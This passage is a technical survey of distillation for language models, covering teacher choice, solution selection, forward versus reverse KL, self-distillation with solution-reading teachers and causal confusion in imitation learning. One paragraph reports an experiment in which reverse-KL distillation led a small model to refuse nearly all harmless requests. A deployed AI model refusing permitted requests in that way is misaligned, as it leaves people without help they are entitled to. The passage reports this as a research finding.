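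A larger comparison confirms that a teacher's own score is a poor guide. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five base models on solutions to the same 5,000 problems from each of eleven reasoning models. The table shows average scores on four maths tests for five of the teachers and two of the learners.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5 3B learner | Qwen3 14B learner |
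| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 54.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than Qwen3 8B for the large learner but a worse one for the small learner. The weakest teachers weren't good for small learners, though, and GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for both. The small Qwen teachers may have done well partly because their solutions resembled text that the Qwen learners already produced. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B also learned best from Qwen3 4B Thinking.

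**A scaling law for teachers.** Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a similar limit in pretraining, where the learner matches the teacher's next-token probabilities on ordinary text. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula of the form

$$L_S = L_T + G(L_T, N_S, D_S).$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the learner's and teacher's losses on real text. The learner has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $G$ measures how far the learner falls short of mimicking the teacher. A better teacher has a lower $L_T$ but is harder to mimic, so $G$ rises. For example, if $L_T$ falls from 2.5 to 2.3 while $G$ rises from 0.1 to 0.35, $L_S$ rises from 2.6 to 2.65.

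The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the learner would have reached by training on the text directly, not on size alone. A learner with more parameters or more data can make use of a better teacher. The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but it describes pretraining on billions of tokens, so a developer can't use it to choose a teacher for a few thousand maths solutions.

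### Choosing solutions that suit the learner

Developers can also select individual solutions, much as they can use feasibility scores to select demonstrations that a robot can follow. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces a method for this called GRAPE. It collects solutions to each problem from several models, discards those with wrong answers, and keeps the one to which the learner gives the highest probability before training. Developers then train the learner on the selected solutions with ordinary SFT.

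Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 on coding and maths tests when trained on solutions chosen by GRAPE. It averaged 38.8 with solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 31.7 with three times as many solutions picked at random. Mistral 7B scored 36.3 with GRAPE and 32.7 with either the strongest model's solutions or the larger random set. Zhang and colleagues also applied GRAPE to existing public training data. Using a third as much data, Llama 3.1 8B outperformed Tulu 3's published SFT model by 3.5%.

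GRAPE can leave out the method a learner needs. Suppose ten people shake hands with each other once, and a small model usually counts the handshakes by adding 9 + 8 + … + 1. A stronger model calculates 10 × 9 / 2. Both get 45, so both solutions pass the check, and GRAPE picks the addition because it is more familiar to the small model. The small model then gets more practice at a method that is impractical for 1,000 people and isn't trained on the formula.

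Yang and colleagues' results show the same problem. They measured how surprising each teacher's solutions were to the learner, Qwen2.5 7B, by the average negative log-probability per token. Magistral Small's solutions were the least surprising of the six sets they compared in detail, at 0.55, and the learner scored 47.6 after training on them. Qwen3 8B's solutions were slightly more surprising, at 0.65, but led to a higher score of 52.0. GPT-OSS-20B's were much more surprising, at 1.36, and led to a score of only 42.7.

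They propose choosing solutions with a low rank–surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(y_k)}{\sum_k -\log \pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

A token's rank is its place in the learner's list of possible next tokens, ordered by probability. A first-choice token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and offers the learner little to learn. A token in 50th place with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of about 7.2 and is too unfamiliar to the learner. A token in second place with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of only 0.87. The learner rarely writes this token but already ranks it near the top, as it might the first step of the handshake formula.

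Ranking the eleven teachers' solutions by this ratio gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the learners' final scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. All the problems were in maths, so the ratio may work less well on other kinds of problems.

Unfamiliar solutions only help a learner with enough capacity to learn from them. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), low-probability solutions brought larger models, but not a model with 1.5 billion parameters, closer to the teacher.

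**Mixing short and long solutions.** Li and colleagues trained learners on both short and long solutions, so that they would see some difficult reasoning without having to imitate it every time. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5 3B averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. Llama 3.2 3B improved less, averaging 35.1, compared with 33.1 for short solutions and 32.5 for long ones. The mixture also kept answers to a reasonable length, about 1,250 tokens on average, compared with 3,385 after training on long solutions alone, when the small model sometimes repeated itself without stopping.

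Findings conflict on whether a small share of long solutions is harmless. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which small models got much worse after training on even a little long data. Kajitsuka and colleagues add that one earlier remedy for the gap between teacher and learner worked largely because its settings led to fewer training updates. A developer trying a mixture should therefore compare runs with the same number of updates and include the untrained model in the comparison.

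If only one solution to a problem is available, a model can rewrite it to suit the learner. The learner can do this itself if the strong model's solution is in its prompt. For example, the handshake formula might become "each of the 10 people shakes 9 hands, but that counts every handshake twice", which may be easier for the learner to continue than a line of algebra.

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives a reason why strong models' solutions may need rewriting. Reinforcement learning trains those models to reach the right answer, whether or not anyone else can learn from their steps. Their solutions often include failed attempts, which can continue to mislead the model after it has abandoned them. A rewrite can remove these attempts, but it may also remove the step where the model identified its mistake. Weak models may need that example most because they make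 more mistakes.

### Training on the learner's own attempts

All of these methods train the learner on text that it did not write. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the solutions and the teacher responds to them, as in DAgger:

1. The learner writes a solution to a problem.
2. At each position in that solution, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the learner's probabilities at those positions closer to the teacher's.

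This gives the learner feedback in situations its own mistakes lead to. In a common variant, the teacher is a copy of the learner that has been given the correct solution.

Developers have to decide how to measure the difference between the two models. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare the usual options, which include the two directions of KL divergence. For whole solutions $y$ to a problem $x$, these are

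$$D(\pi_T\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad D(\pi\|\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first, forward KL, averages over the teacher's solutions and becomes large if the teacher writes solutions that the learner would almost never write. SFT on the teacher's samples minimises forward KL, because only $\pi(y\mid x)$ changes during training. The second, reverse KL, averages over the learner's solutions and becomes large if the learner writes solutions that the teacher would almost never write.

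### A method the learner executes badly

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the learner can't do everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher counts handshakes by addition (method A) half the time and with the formula (method B) the other half. The learner carries out A exactly as the teacher does, but its clumsiness with B adds 3 nats to the reverse KL whenever it uses B. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and 3 nats means that the learner's versions of B are typically about 20 times less likely under the teacher than under the learner.) Assume that more training can't make the learner less clumsy and can only change $q$, its probability of choosing B.

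With forward KL, the part that depends on $q$ is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{1-q}+\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{q},$$

which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$. The clumsiness adds a constant, because the teacher's samples contain B half the time whatever the learner does. A learner that matches those samples therefore keeps using B 50% of the time.

With reverse KL over whole solutions, the learner pays for its clumsiness only when it uses B, so the total is

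$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1/2}+q\left(\log\frac{q}{1/2}+3\right).$$

This is smallest at

$$q=\frac{e^{-3}}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 4.7\%.$$

The divergence falls from 1.5 nats at $q=50\%$ to 0.64 nats. The learner now almost always uses the method it can carry out, so its answers are more reliable. But it now rarely uses the formula, so it is no better prepared for the 1,000-person case.

Most implementations compare next-token probabilities one position at a time, treating the text so far as fixed, and add up the differences instead of comparing whole solutions. Suppose the first token determines the method, and the teacher gives A and B equal probability. The comparison at that position pulls the learner towards 50% for each. The clumsy steps come later, and the corrections at those steps don't affect the first token. Scoring each token separately with reverse KL still discourages tokens that the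 teacher finds unlikely, but it loses the preference for methods that the learner can finish.

Strauss and colleagues prove that whole-answer reverse KL favours tokens after which the learner and the teacher already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. This preference can be harmful. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to match Qwen3 8B, which refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. With whole-answer reverse KL, the learner refused nearly all of them, presumably because refusals are easy to copy once they have begun. Scoring one token at a time avoided this problem.

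The direction of KL also matters when the comparison is token by token, because it affects how strongly training teaches the learner a token it considers unlikely. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the learner gives the right one a probability of 0.01% while the teacher gives it 90%. Training adjusts the score behind each probability according to the gradient of the divergence with respect to that score. The gradient's size is about 0.9 with forward KL and 0.001 with reverse KL, because reverse KL multiplies the gradient by the learner's own probability.

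When Strauss and colleagues taught a model to use programming interfaces that had come out after its release, forward KL succeeded and reverse KL struggled. When the learner already had some skill at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better, especially if the teacher was much stronger. So reverse KL seems suited to making a learner more reliable at tasks it can partly do, and forward KL to teaching it things it would almost never try.

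### Teacher strength still matters

The choice of teacher still matters in on-policy training. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B Base with four teachers, and the one with the highest test scores was the least effective. The paper's explanation is that a teacher is more effective when its token scores better separate the learner's correct solutions from its wrong ones, and a strong teacher may separate them poorly if it reasons very differently from the learner.

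*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the same learner and also found that a lower-scoring teacher with more similar reasoning worked better. But similarity isn't enough, because a teacher that reasons like the learner may have nothing new to teach it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the learner's mistakes can also lead to text so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. If a weak model has misread a problem in its first line, the teacher's probabilities for line 40 may be of little use in solving it.

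### Teachers that make random mistakes

On-policy distillation can also help when the learner is perfectly capable of copying the teacher but the teacher makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator that follows a good policy $\pi^*$ most of the time but takes a random action with probability $\eta$:

$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu,$$

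where $\nu$ is the distribution of the random actions. The learner sees only the noisy demonstrator but should do as well as $\pi^*$.

Long recordings are a problem because they are more likely to contain a mistake, and everything after a mistake may show only what to do in a situation that $\pi^*$ would never have reached. With an error rate of 1% per token, 37% of 100-token solutions contain no errors, but only about 1 in 23,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens do.

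When the learner writes the solution and asks the demonstrator about each step, bad advice on one step doesn't affect the steps that follow. The demonstrator is right 99% of the time on each step, however long the solution is.

Let $H$ be the length of a solution, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\epsilon$ the allowed shortfall. If $\pi^*$ always takes the same action in a given situation, the number of solutions needed is roughly

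$$\underbrace{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)^{H+2}}}_{\text{recordings only}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(1+\rho)\big)^2}}_{\text{on-policy}},$$

where $\rho$ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. At $\eta=1\%$ and $H=1{,}000$, noise multiplies the number of recordings by about 24,000 in the worst case. If the noise is spread over many tokens, it adds only about 2% to the on-policy number. Foster and colleagues had proved that the number of recordings need not grow with length, but their demonstrator's recordings contained no such noise.

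Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small model that adds 31 numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. The model learned nothing with SFT or standard on-policy distillation, but reached perfect accuracy with their own version, NAIL. The main difference is that in NAIL the learner writes its most likely token at each step instead of sampling one, so its attempts contain fewer accidental errors.

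They also trained a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on school maths problems, using a 1-billion-parameter teacher. With the teacher's normal output, all the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT. When they made the output so random that the teacher solved no problems, only NAIL with reverse KL still taught the learner anything.

Such extreme noise is a stress test, and real teachers' mistakes are rarely so random. A teacher that never divides by two when counting handshakes will give the learner wrong advice at that step every time.

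## Teachers that are shown the answer

A weak learner often can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger teacher. Using a copy of the learner as the teacher avoids this problem, but the copy has nothing to teach unless it has information the learner lacks. On-policy self-distillation gives the copy a worked solution or other privileged information, then trains the learner to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the copy's on the learner's own attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counted more than two hundred papers on the method by August 2026.

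### One model in two roles

Let $x$ be a problem, $c$ the worked solution and $y$ the learner's attempt. The teacher $\pi_0$ is a copy of the learner $\pi$ from before training. As in other on-policy distillation, the learner writes an attempt and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token, but this teacher has also read $c$. Training reduces the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution, $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})$, and the learner's, $\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})$:

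$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Suppose the problem is to count the handshakes among ten people, and the learner has written "Each person shakes 9 hands, so the total is". The learner gives "90" a probability of 0.8 as the next token, while the teacher, which has been shown the solution, gives it 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the learner's score for "90" is the difference, 0.7, so training lowers that score and raises the scores of tokens that the teacher considers more probable than the learner does. A reward based only on the final answer would show that the attempt was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

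The method therefore gives feedback at every token, as distillation does, without needing a larger model. The teacher can't be too skilled for the learner, because both start with the same weights. Kaplan and colleagues also used a copy of the learner as a teacher, but they gave it no extra information and used it to keep the learner from forgetting old facts.

### Early successes

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, using worked solutions to maths problems. The paper reports that it gave better results than training on another model's solutions and used generated text more efficiently than reinforcement learning. According to Robert and Qader, the learner wrote one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind TruthRL, used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

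Qwen3 1.7B's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, peaked at 43.9% during training with this method and ended at 41.1%. Using less text also doesn't shorten training by the same proportion. In a later comparison with equal budgets, each training step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

Other researchers gave the teacher different information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) ran the learner's programs and showed the teacher the error messages. Robert and Qader report that their model solved 48.8% of problems on a coding test, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation reduced forgetting when a model learned new tasks. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) also trained language models using privileged information, aiming to build that information into the models' weights.

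### Reasoning models that got worse

Robert and Qader also report a relative loss of up to 17% for models that reason at length before answering. This figure comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), which trained five such models with teachers that were shown the solutions and tested them on three maths competitions. The average score of Qwen3 1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a loss of 6.4 percentage points, or 17% of its original score. The other four models lost between 0.8 and 5.7 points.

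To test whether showing the teacher the solution caused the damage, Kaur and colleagues trained the same small model with a larger teacher, both with and without giving that teacher the solution.

| Teacher | Reads the solution | Learner's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the learner | Yes | 30.8% |

Training with the larger teacher improved the models, but training made them worse when that teacher was given the solution. The loss appeared mainly when the models could use 32,000 tokens or more to reason. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before training or better. They had learned to write shorter answers, as the teacher does, but could not match its accuracy without the solution.

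The proposed explanation is that a teacher that has read the answer has no need to hesitate or recheck, so it gives a low probability to words like "wait" or "maybe", which the learner often writes just where it might change direction. Training then discourages a habit that the learner needs when it has no solution to read. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the learner did. The learner wrote "wait" 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 2.5 times after training with the 8B teacher that read the solution, and 3.8 times after training with the same teacher without the solution.

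Imitating a teacher that has read the solution resembles policy averaging. The learner cannot tell which solution the teacher has read, so at best it can average over teachers that are each confident of a different solution. None of these teachers needs to search for a solution or recheck it.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much seeing a solution changes the way a model reasons. On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 182.5 words such as "perhaps" and "wait" per answer when working alone, and 8.8 when it could read a full solution. Part of the drop came from its answers being much shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from 14 to fewer than 5.

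They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it was trained on answers it had written alone, and to 20.2% when it was trained instead on answers written with the solution in view. Since all the answers were correct, the harm came from how they were written. With on-policy self-distillation, the score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, compared with the 17% in the review.

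To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues penalised ten words of uncertainty during ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This supports the explanation, but penalising a word even in correct solutions may disrupt reasoning in other ways.

The same self-distillation method improved results in chemistry while reducing expressions of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the test questions were. The chemistry set had six main kinds of question, which appeared in both training and testing, while the maths tests contained new kinds of problem. When they trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, the model quickly scored well on those problems with answers up to eight times shorter. It still did worse on new competition problems, and its scores fell most with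 the smallest training sets. Hesitation seems to be useful mainly on unfamiliar questions.

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that teachers discouraged words that express hesitation both in a set-up that improved the learner and in one that made it worse, so suppressed hesitation doesn't fully explain the difference. In the first set-up, leaving these words out of the loss barely changed how often the learner used them and did not raise its accuracy.

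Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering the Teacher* that learners also sometimes justify a step by citing a reference solution they were never given. The researchers changed the teacher's internal activations while it scored the learner's attempt, so that it mentioned the reference less and reconsidered more. The learner then cited a reference and reconsidered at about the original rates, and its accuracy was higher than with ordinary self-distillation.

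Self-distillation can raise a model's average score while making its solutions less varied. Robert and Qader cite an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which it raised Qwen3 8B's success rate on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The teacher usually saw a common kind of solution, so training made common approaches more likely and rare ones less likely.

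### A second difference between teacher and learner

Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, in what is called thinking mode, or answer more directly. In the original method, the learner writes its attempts with thinking mode off, and the teacher scores them with it on. The teacher therefore has two advantages over the learner, the solution and thinking mode.

The results also depend on whether the learner trains with thinking mode on. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) applied Shenfeld and colleagues' method to Qwen3 4B and always tested the model in thinking mode. Training with thinking mode on lowered the model's scores on three competitions by 9.8, 10.8 and 8.3 points, while training with it off largely preserved them.

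In autumn 2026, several groups tried to separate the effect of seeing the solution from the effect of thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared teachers that read the solution with teachers that read only the problem, all in thinking mode, while the learners trained without it. After 100 training steps, learners with problem-only teachers scored higher by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, though the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When the learners took the tests in thinking mode, the differences were small and inconsistent.

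A model can learn to answer better in its direct mode when its teacher is a copy of itself in thinking mode, even if the teacher isn't shown the solution. Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage. Students whose teacher was shown the solution were 1 to 2 points ahead of those whose teacher wasn't after 20 steps, but they were behind by step 100.

The teachers were able to use the solution. On problems that the 8B model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, the teacher succeeded in 58.6% of attempts with the solution and in none without it. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers that had seen the solution spotted only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake. A teacher can apparently continue to the right answer without noticing where the learner went wrong, which may limit the value of its feedback.

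### Wrong solutions and solutions to other problems

If the content of the solution matters, wrong or irrelevant solutions should produce worse learners. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with a thinking-mode teacher and varied what the teacher read. The table shows the learner's gains in thinking mode after 100 training steps, measured on problems like those in training.

| What the teacher reads besides the problem | Gain in points |
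| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The right answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A full record of the reasoning | 2.4 |

A teacher shown no solution still produced more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The solution's relevance still seems to matter, since replacing the polished solution with one to a different problem lowered accuracy by about 2 points, leaving a gain close to that of the teacher with no solution.

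Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, used correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, all written by a stronger model. On text problems, the learner gained 1.95 points with either kind. On image problems, it gained 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions to the image problems was more sensitive to mistakes: the learner gained 2.1 points from correct solutions and 0.9 from incorrect ones.

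A wrong solution to the right problem can still contain mostly useful reasoning. The stronger model had solved each of these problems at least once, so many of its wrong solutions were probably close to correct. The training signal also depended little on the final answer, because 69% of the learner's attempts reached the token limit before giving an answer.

Radevski and colleagues measured how closely different solutions agreed in the direction they pushed the learner's probabilities, where 1 means the same direction. On text problems, a correct and an incorrect solution scored 0.86, nearly the same as two correct ones (0.89). A solution to another problem still scored 0.63, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's thinking mode. On image problems, the unrelated solution scored only 0.34 and gave a much weaker signal overall.

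The image results are therefore some of the better evidence that the content of the solutions matters. The gain on image problems was 3.7 points when the teacher read the stronger model's correct solutions, but only 1.0 points when it read the learner's own. The improvement was greatest on problems that the stronger model could solve and the learner originally could not, where accuracy rose by about 11 to 12 points, compared with 5 after fine-tuning on correct solutions.

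### Moving away from the teacher

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, describing the solution-reading teacher as a switch that controls how much a model thinks. Moving the learner towards the teacher makes it think less, and moving it away makes it think more. Neither teacher nor learner used thinking mode in the experiments. Training Qwen3 1.7B to match the teacher shortened its average answer from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

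They then reversed the direction of training. If $p$ is the learner's probability for a token and $q$ is the teacher's, the new target is proportional to

$$p\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^n,$$

where $n$ sets the strength of the reversal. Suppose the next token must be "wait" or "so", and "wait" has a probability of 30% for the learner and 10% for the teacher. The target for "wait" is 33% at $n=0.1$ and 62% at $n=1$.

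With $n=0.1$, the three model sizes reached peak scores of 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3%, up from roughly 14%, 23% and 26%. Training with solutions to unrelated problems worked nearly as well. More thinking did not always help, and with $n=1$ answers eventually ran into the 32,000-token limit and scores dropped to zero.

These gains are large, but Kaur and colleagues found that the same models scored 50%, 73% and 76% on the same test in thinking mode before any extra training. Moving away from the teacher seems to make the direct mode behave more like the thinking mode the model already had. The experiment doesn't test whether a learner can acquire something from a solution by moving towards the teacher. The scores are also peaks from single training runs on 30 problems.

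He and colleagues argue that the original method works for the same reason, because it caps how much each possible next token can add to the loss. Tokens above the cap no longer pull the learner towards the teacher. If $Q$ is the teacher's total probability for these tokens, the loss has the same gradient as one with the target

$$r(v)=\begin{cases}Q\,p(v) & \text{for tokens above the cap,}\\ q(v)+Q\,p(v) & \text{for all others.}\end{cases}$$

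In the example above, the teacher gives "so" 90%, which is over the cap. The target for "wait" becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. The learner's probability for "wait" therefore rises from 30%, although the teacher gives it 10%.

How often the reversal happens depends on the cap. Zhao and colleagues set it at 0.05, according to Zhang and colleagues, while He and colleagues set it at one ten-millionth. At 0.05, the reversal occurs only where the two models clearly disagree, but at the smaller cap it occurs for almost any token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the learner does. He and colleagues' measurements therefore don't establish that learners move away from the teacher under the original setting.

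Putting both teacher and learner in thinking mode is a better test of whether showing the teacher the solution helps the learner. A teacher that sees only the problem is then identical to the learner, so any improvement must depend on the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found that standard self-distillation lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points in this setting. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution without the problem, raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Thinking mode therefore seems to account for much of the benefit in the original set-up, but the solution can help when training filters out the shortcuts it provides.

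### Choosing what the teacher reads

If a full solution discourages the learner from working things out, a hint might be better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model turn each solution into three short hints that left out the answer. One named a method, one suggested a way to view the problem, and one gave only the problem's category. For the handshakes, these might be "combinations", "count the pairs in a group" and "a counting problem". The table shows average scores on three competitions, using each model's best checkpoint for each competition.

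| What the teacher reads | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Method | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Way to view the problem | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the 4B and 8B models, the best hints led to scores 1.4 and 1.6 points higher than the full solution, but for the 1.7B model no hint matched it. A small model may need the steps because it can't reconstruct them from a hint. In repeated runs of the two larger models, the hints about category and viewpoint kept an average advantage of 0.25 to 0.96 points. The category hint averaged only 18 tokens, so much of the gain over the untrained models may come from the teacher's thinking mode, which a run with no hint would have tested.

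Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, had the learner make several attempts at each problem. The teacher read the shortest correct attempt and scored the beginning of the longest wrong one. Combined with GRPO, this method gave Qwen3 8B an average of 65.6%, compared with 64.8% for a teacher with a reference solution and 64.0% for GRPO alone. For the smaller models, the reference solution worked better overall, perhaps because their own correct attempts were less reliable guides.

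**Corrections and feedback.** Kara and Ersoy had another model rewrite only the wrong steps in the learner's attempt. Robert and Qader report that this correction beat the full solution by 5.3 points. The correction changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the learner had gone wrong, while a full solution changed them throughout the attempt. The error messages in Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiments are also specific to each attempt.

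Robert and Qader propose that showing a teacher extra information helps only if the learner can reconstruct that information when it acts, and they rank the final answer alone as the riskiest kind. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues with a teacher stronger than the learner, showing the teacher only the answer lowered the learner's score from 63.0% to 59.5%, while showing it step-by-step hints raised the score to 71.3%. The ranking fits less well in self-distillation, where a model acts as its own teacher. Kaur and colleagues found that the answer alone did less damage than a full solution, and Tian and colleagues found the two almost equally useful for their larger models.

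Showing the teacher the full solution has done the most harm when the learner's training attempts were long pieces of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, solutions and tests the same, but changed the attempts the teacher scored from short direct answers to long ones in thinking mode. This turned gains into losses for both Qwen3 1.7B and SmolLM3 3B, a model from another family.

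## Learners that know more than their demonstrators

A learner sometimes knows more than its demonstrator. Suppose a person writing training answers gets 80% of the questions right, while the model could have got 95% right by itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards the model for copying the person's mistakes too, so a model that copies the person perfectly scores 80%.

The model may still have the right answers stored. As Gao points out in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the model may gather information and then discard it to match the demonstrator's worse decision, and people who test the model may underestimate what it knows. Extra information can do more harm than this if the learner uses it in ways the demonstrator never did.

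### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. This error, in which the learner mistakes a by-product of the demonstrator's action for its cause, is called causal confusion.

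This mistake barely lowers a policy's accuracy on the recordings. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and the driver brakes for 3 seconds out of every 30. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is on is 99.8% accurate, because it is wrong in only two of every 900 images, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends. When the policy drives, however, it never brakes, because the light stays off until someone brakes. Intervening by switching the light on would reveal the error, since the driver would not brake in response.

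De Haan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the demonstrator's previous action to what the learner could see, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Learners with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match learners without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input made the learner better at predicting the demonstrator's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

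They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But when driving, it did worse on both measures, averaging 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, though the results varied widely.

Their remedy is to find out which inputs matter by experiment:

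1. Train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible subset.
2. Let policies with different subsets act, and record the total reward each one earns.
3. Estimate from these rewards which inputs help, and keep the best subset.

In the car and hopper tasks, this took tens of attempts to get close to the performance of a learner without the misleading input. If there is no reward, the demonstrator can say what to do in situations where the policies disagree. This worked on the car and hopper tasks with far fewer questions than DAgger, but it failed on the Atari games. The method also needs each input to represent a separate fact, so images have to go through an encoder first.

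Researchers later looked for remedies that don't require such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recordings to address learners that repeat their previous action, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to find a cup by looking at the bowl that always stood next to it during training. The demonstrator knew that only the cup mattered, but the recordings didn't show this. *GABRIL* (2025) adds some of the missing information by recording where the demonstrator looks.

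*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard and says nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Its recent examples include robot policies that associate actions with a camera angle and ignore spoken or written instructions. It notes that some researchers attribute such failures to unfamiliar situations rather than causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, because relying on the brake light does no harm until the learner's own actions determine when the light comes on.

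### Copying the steps or pursuing the goal

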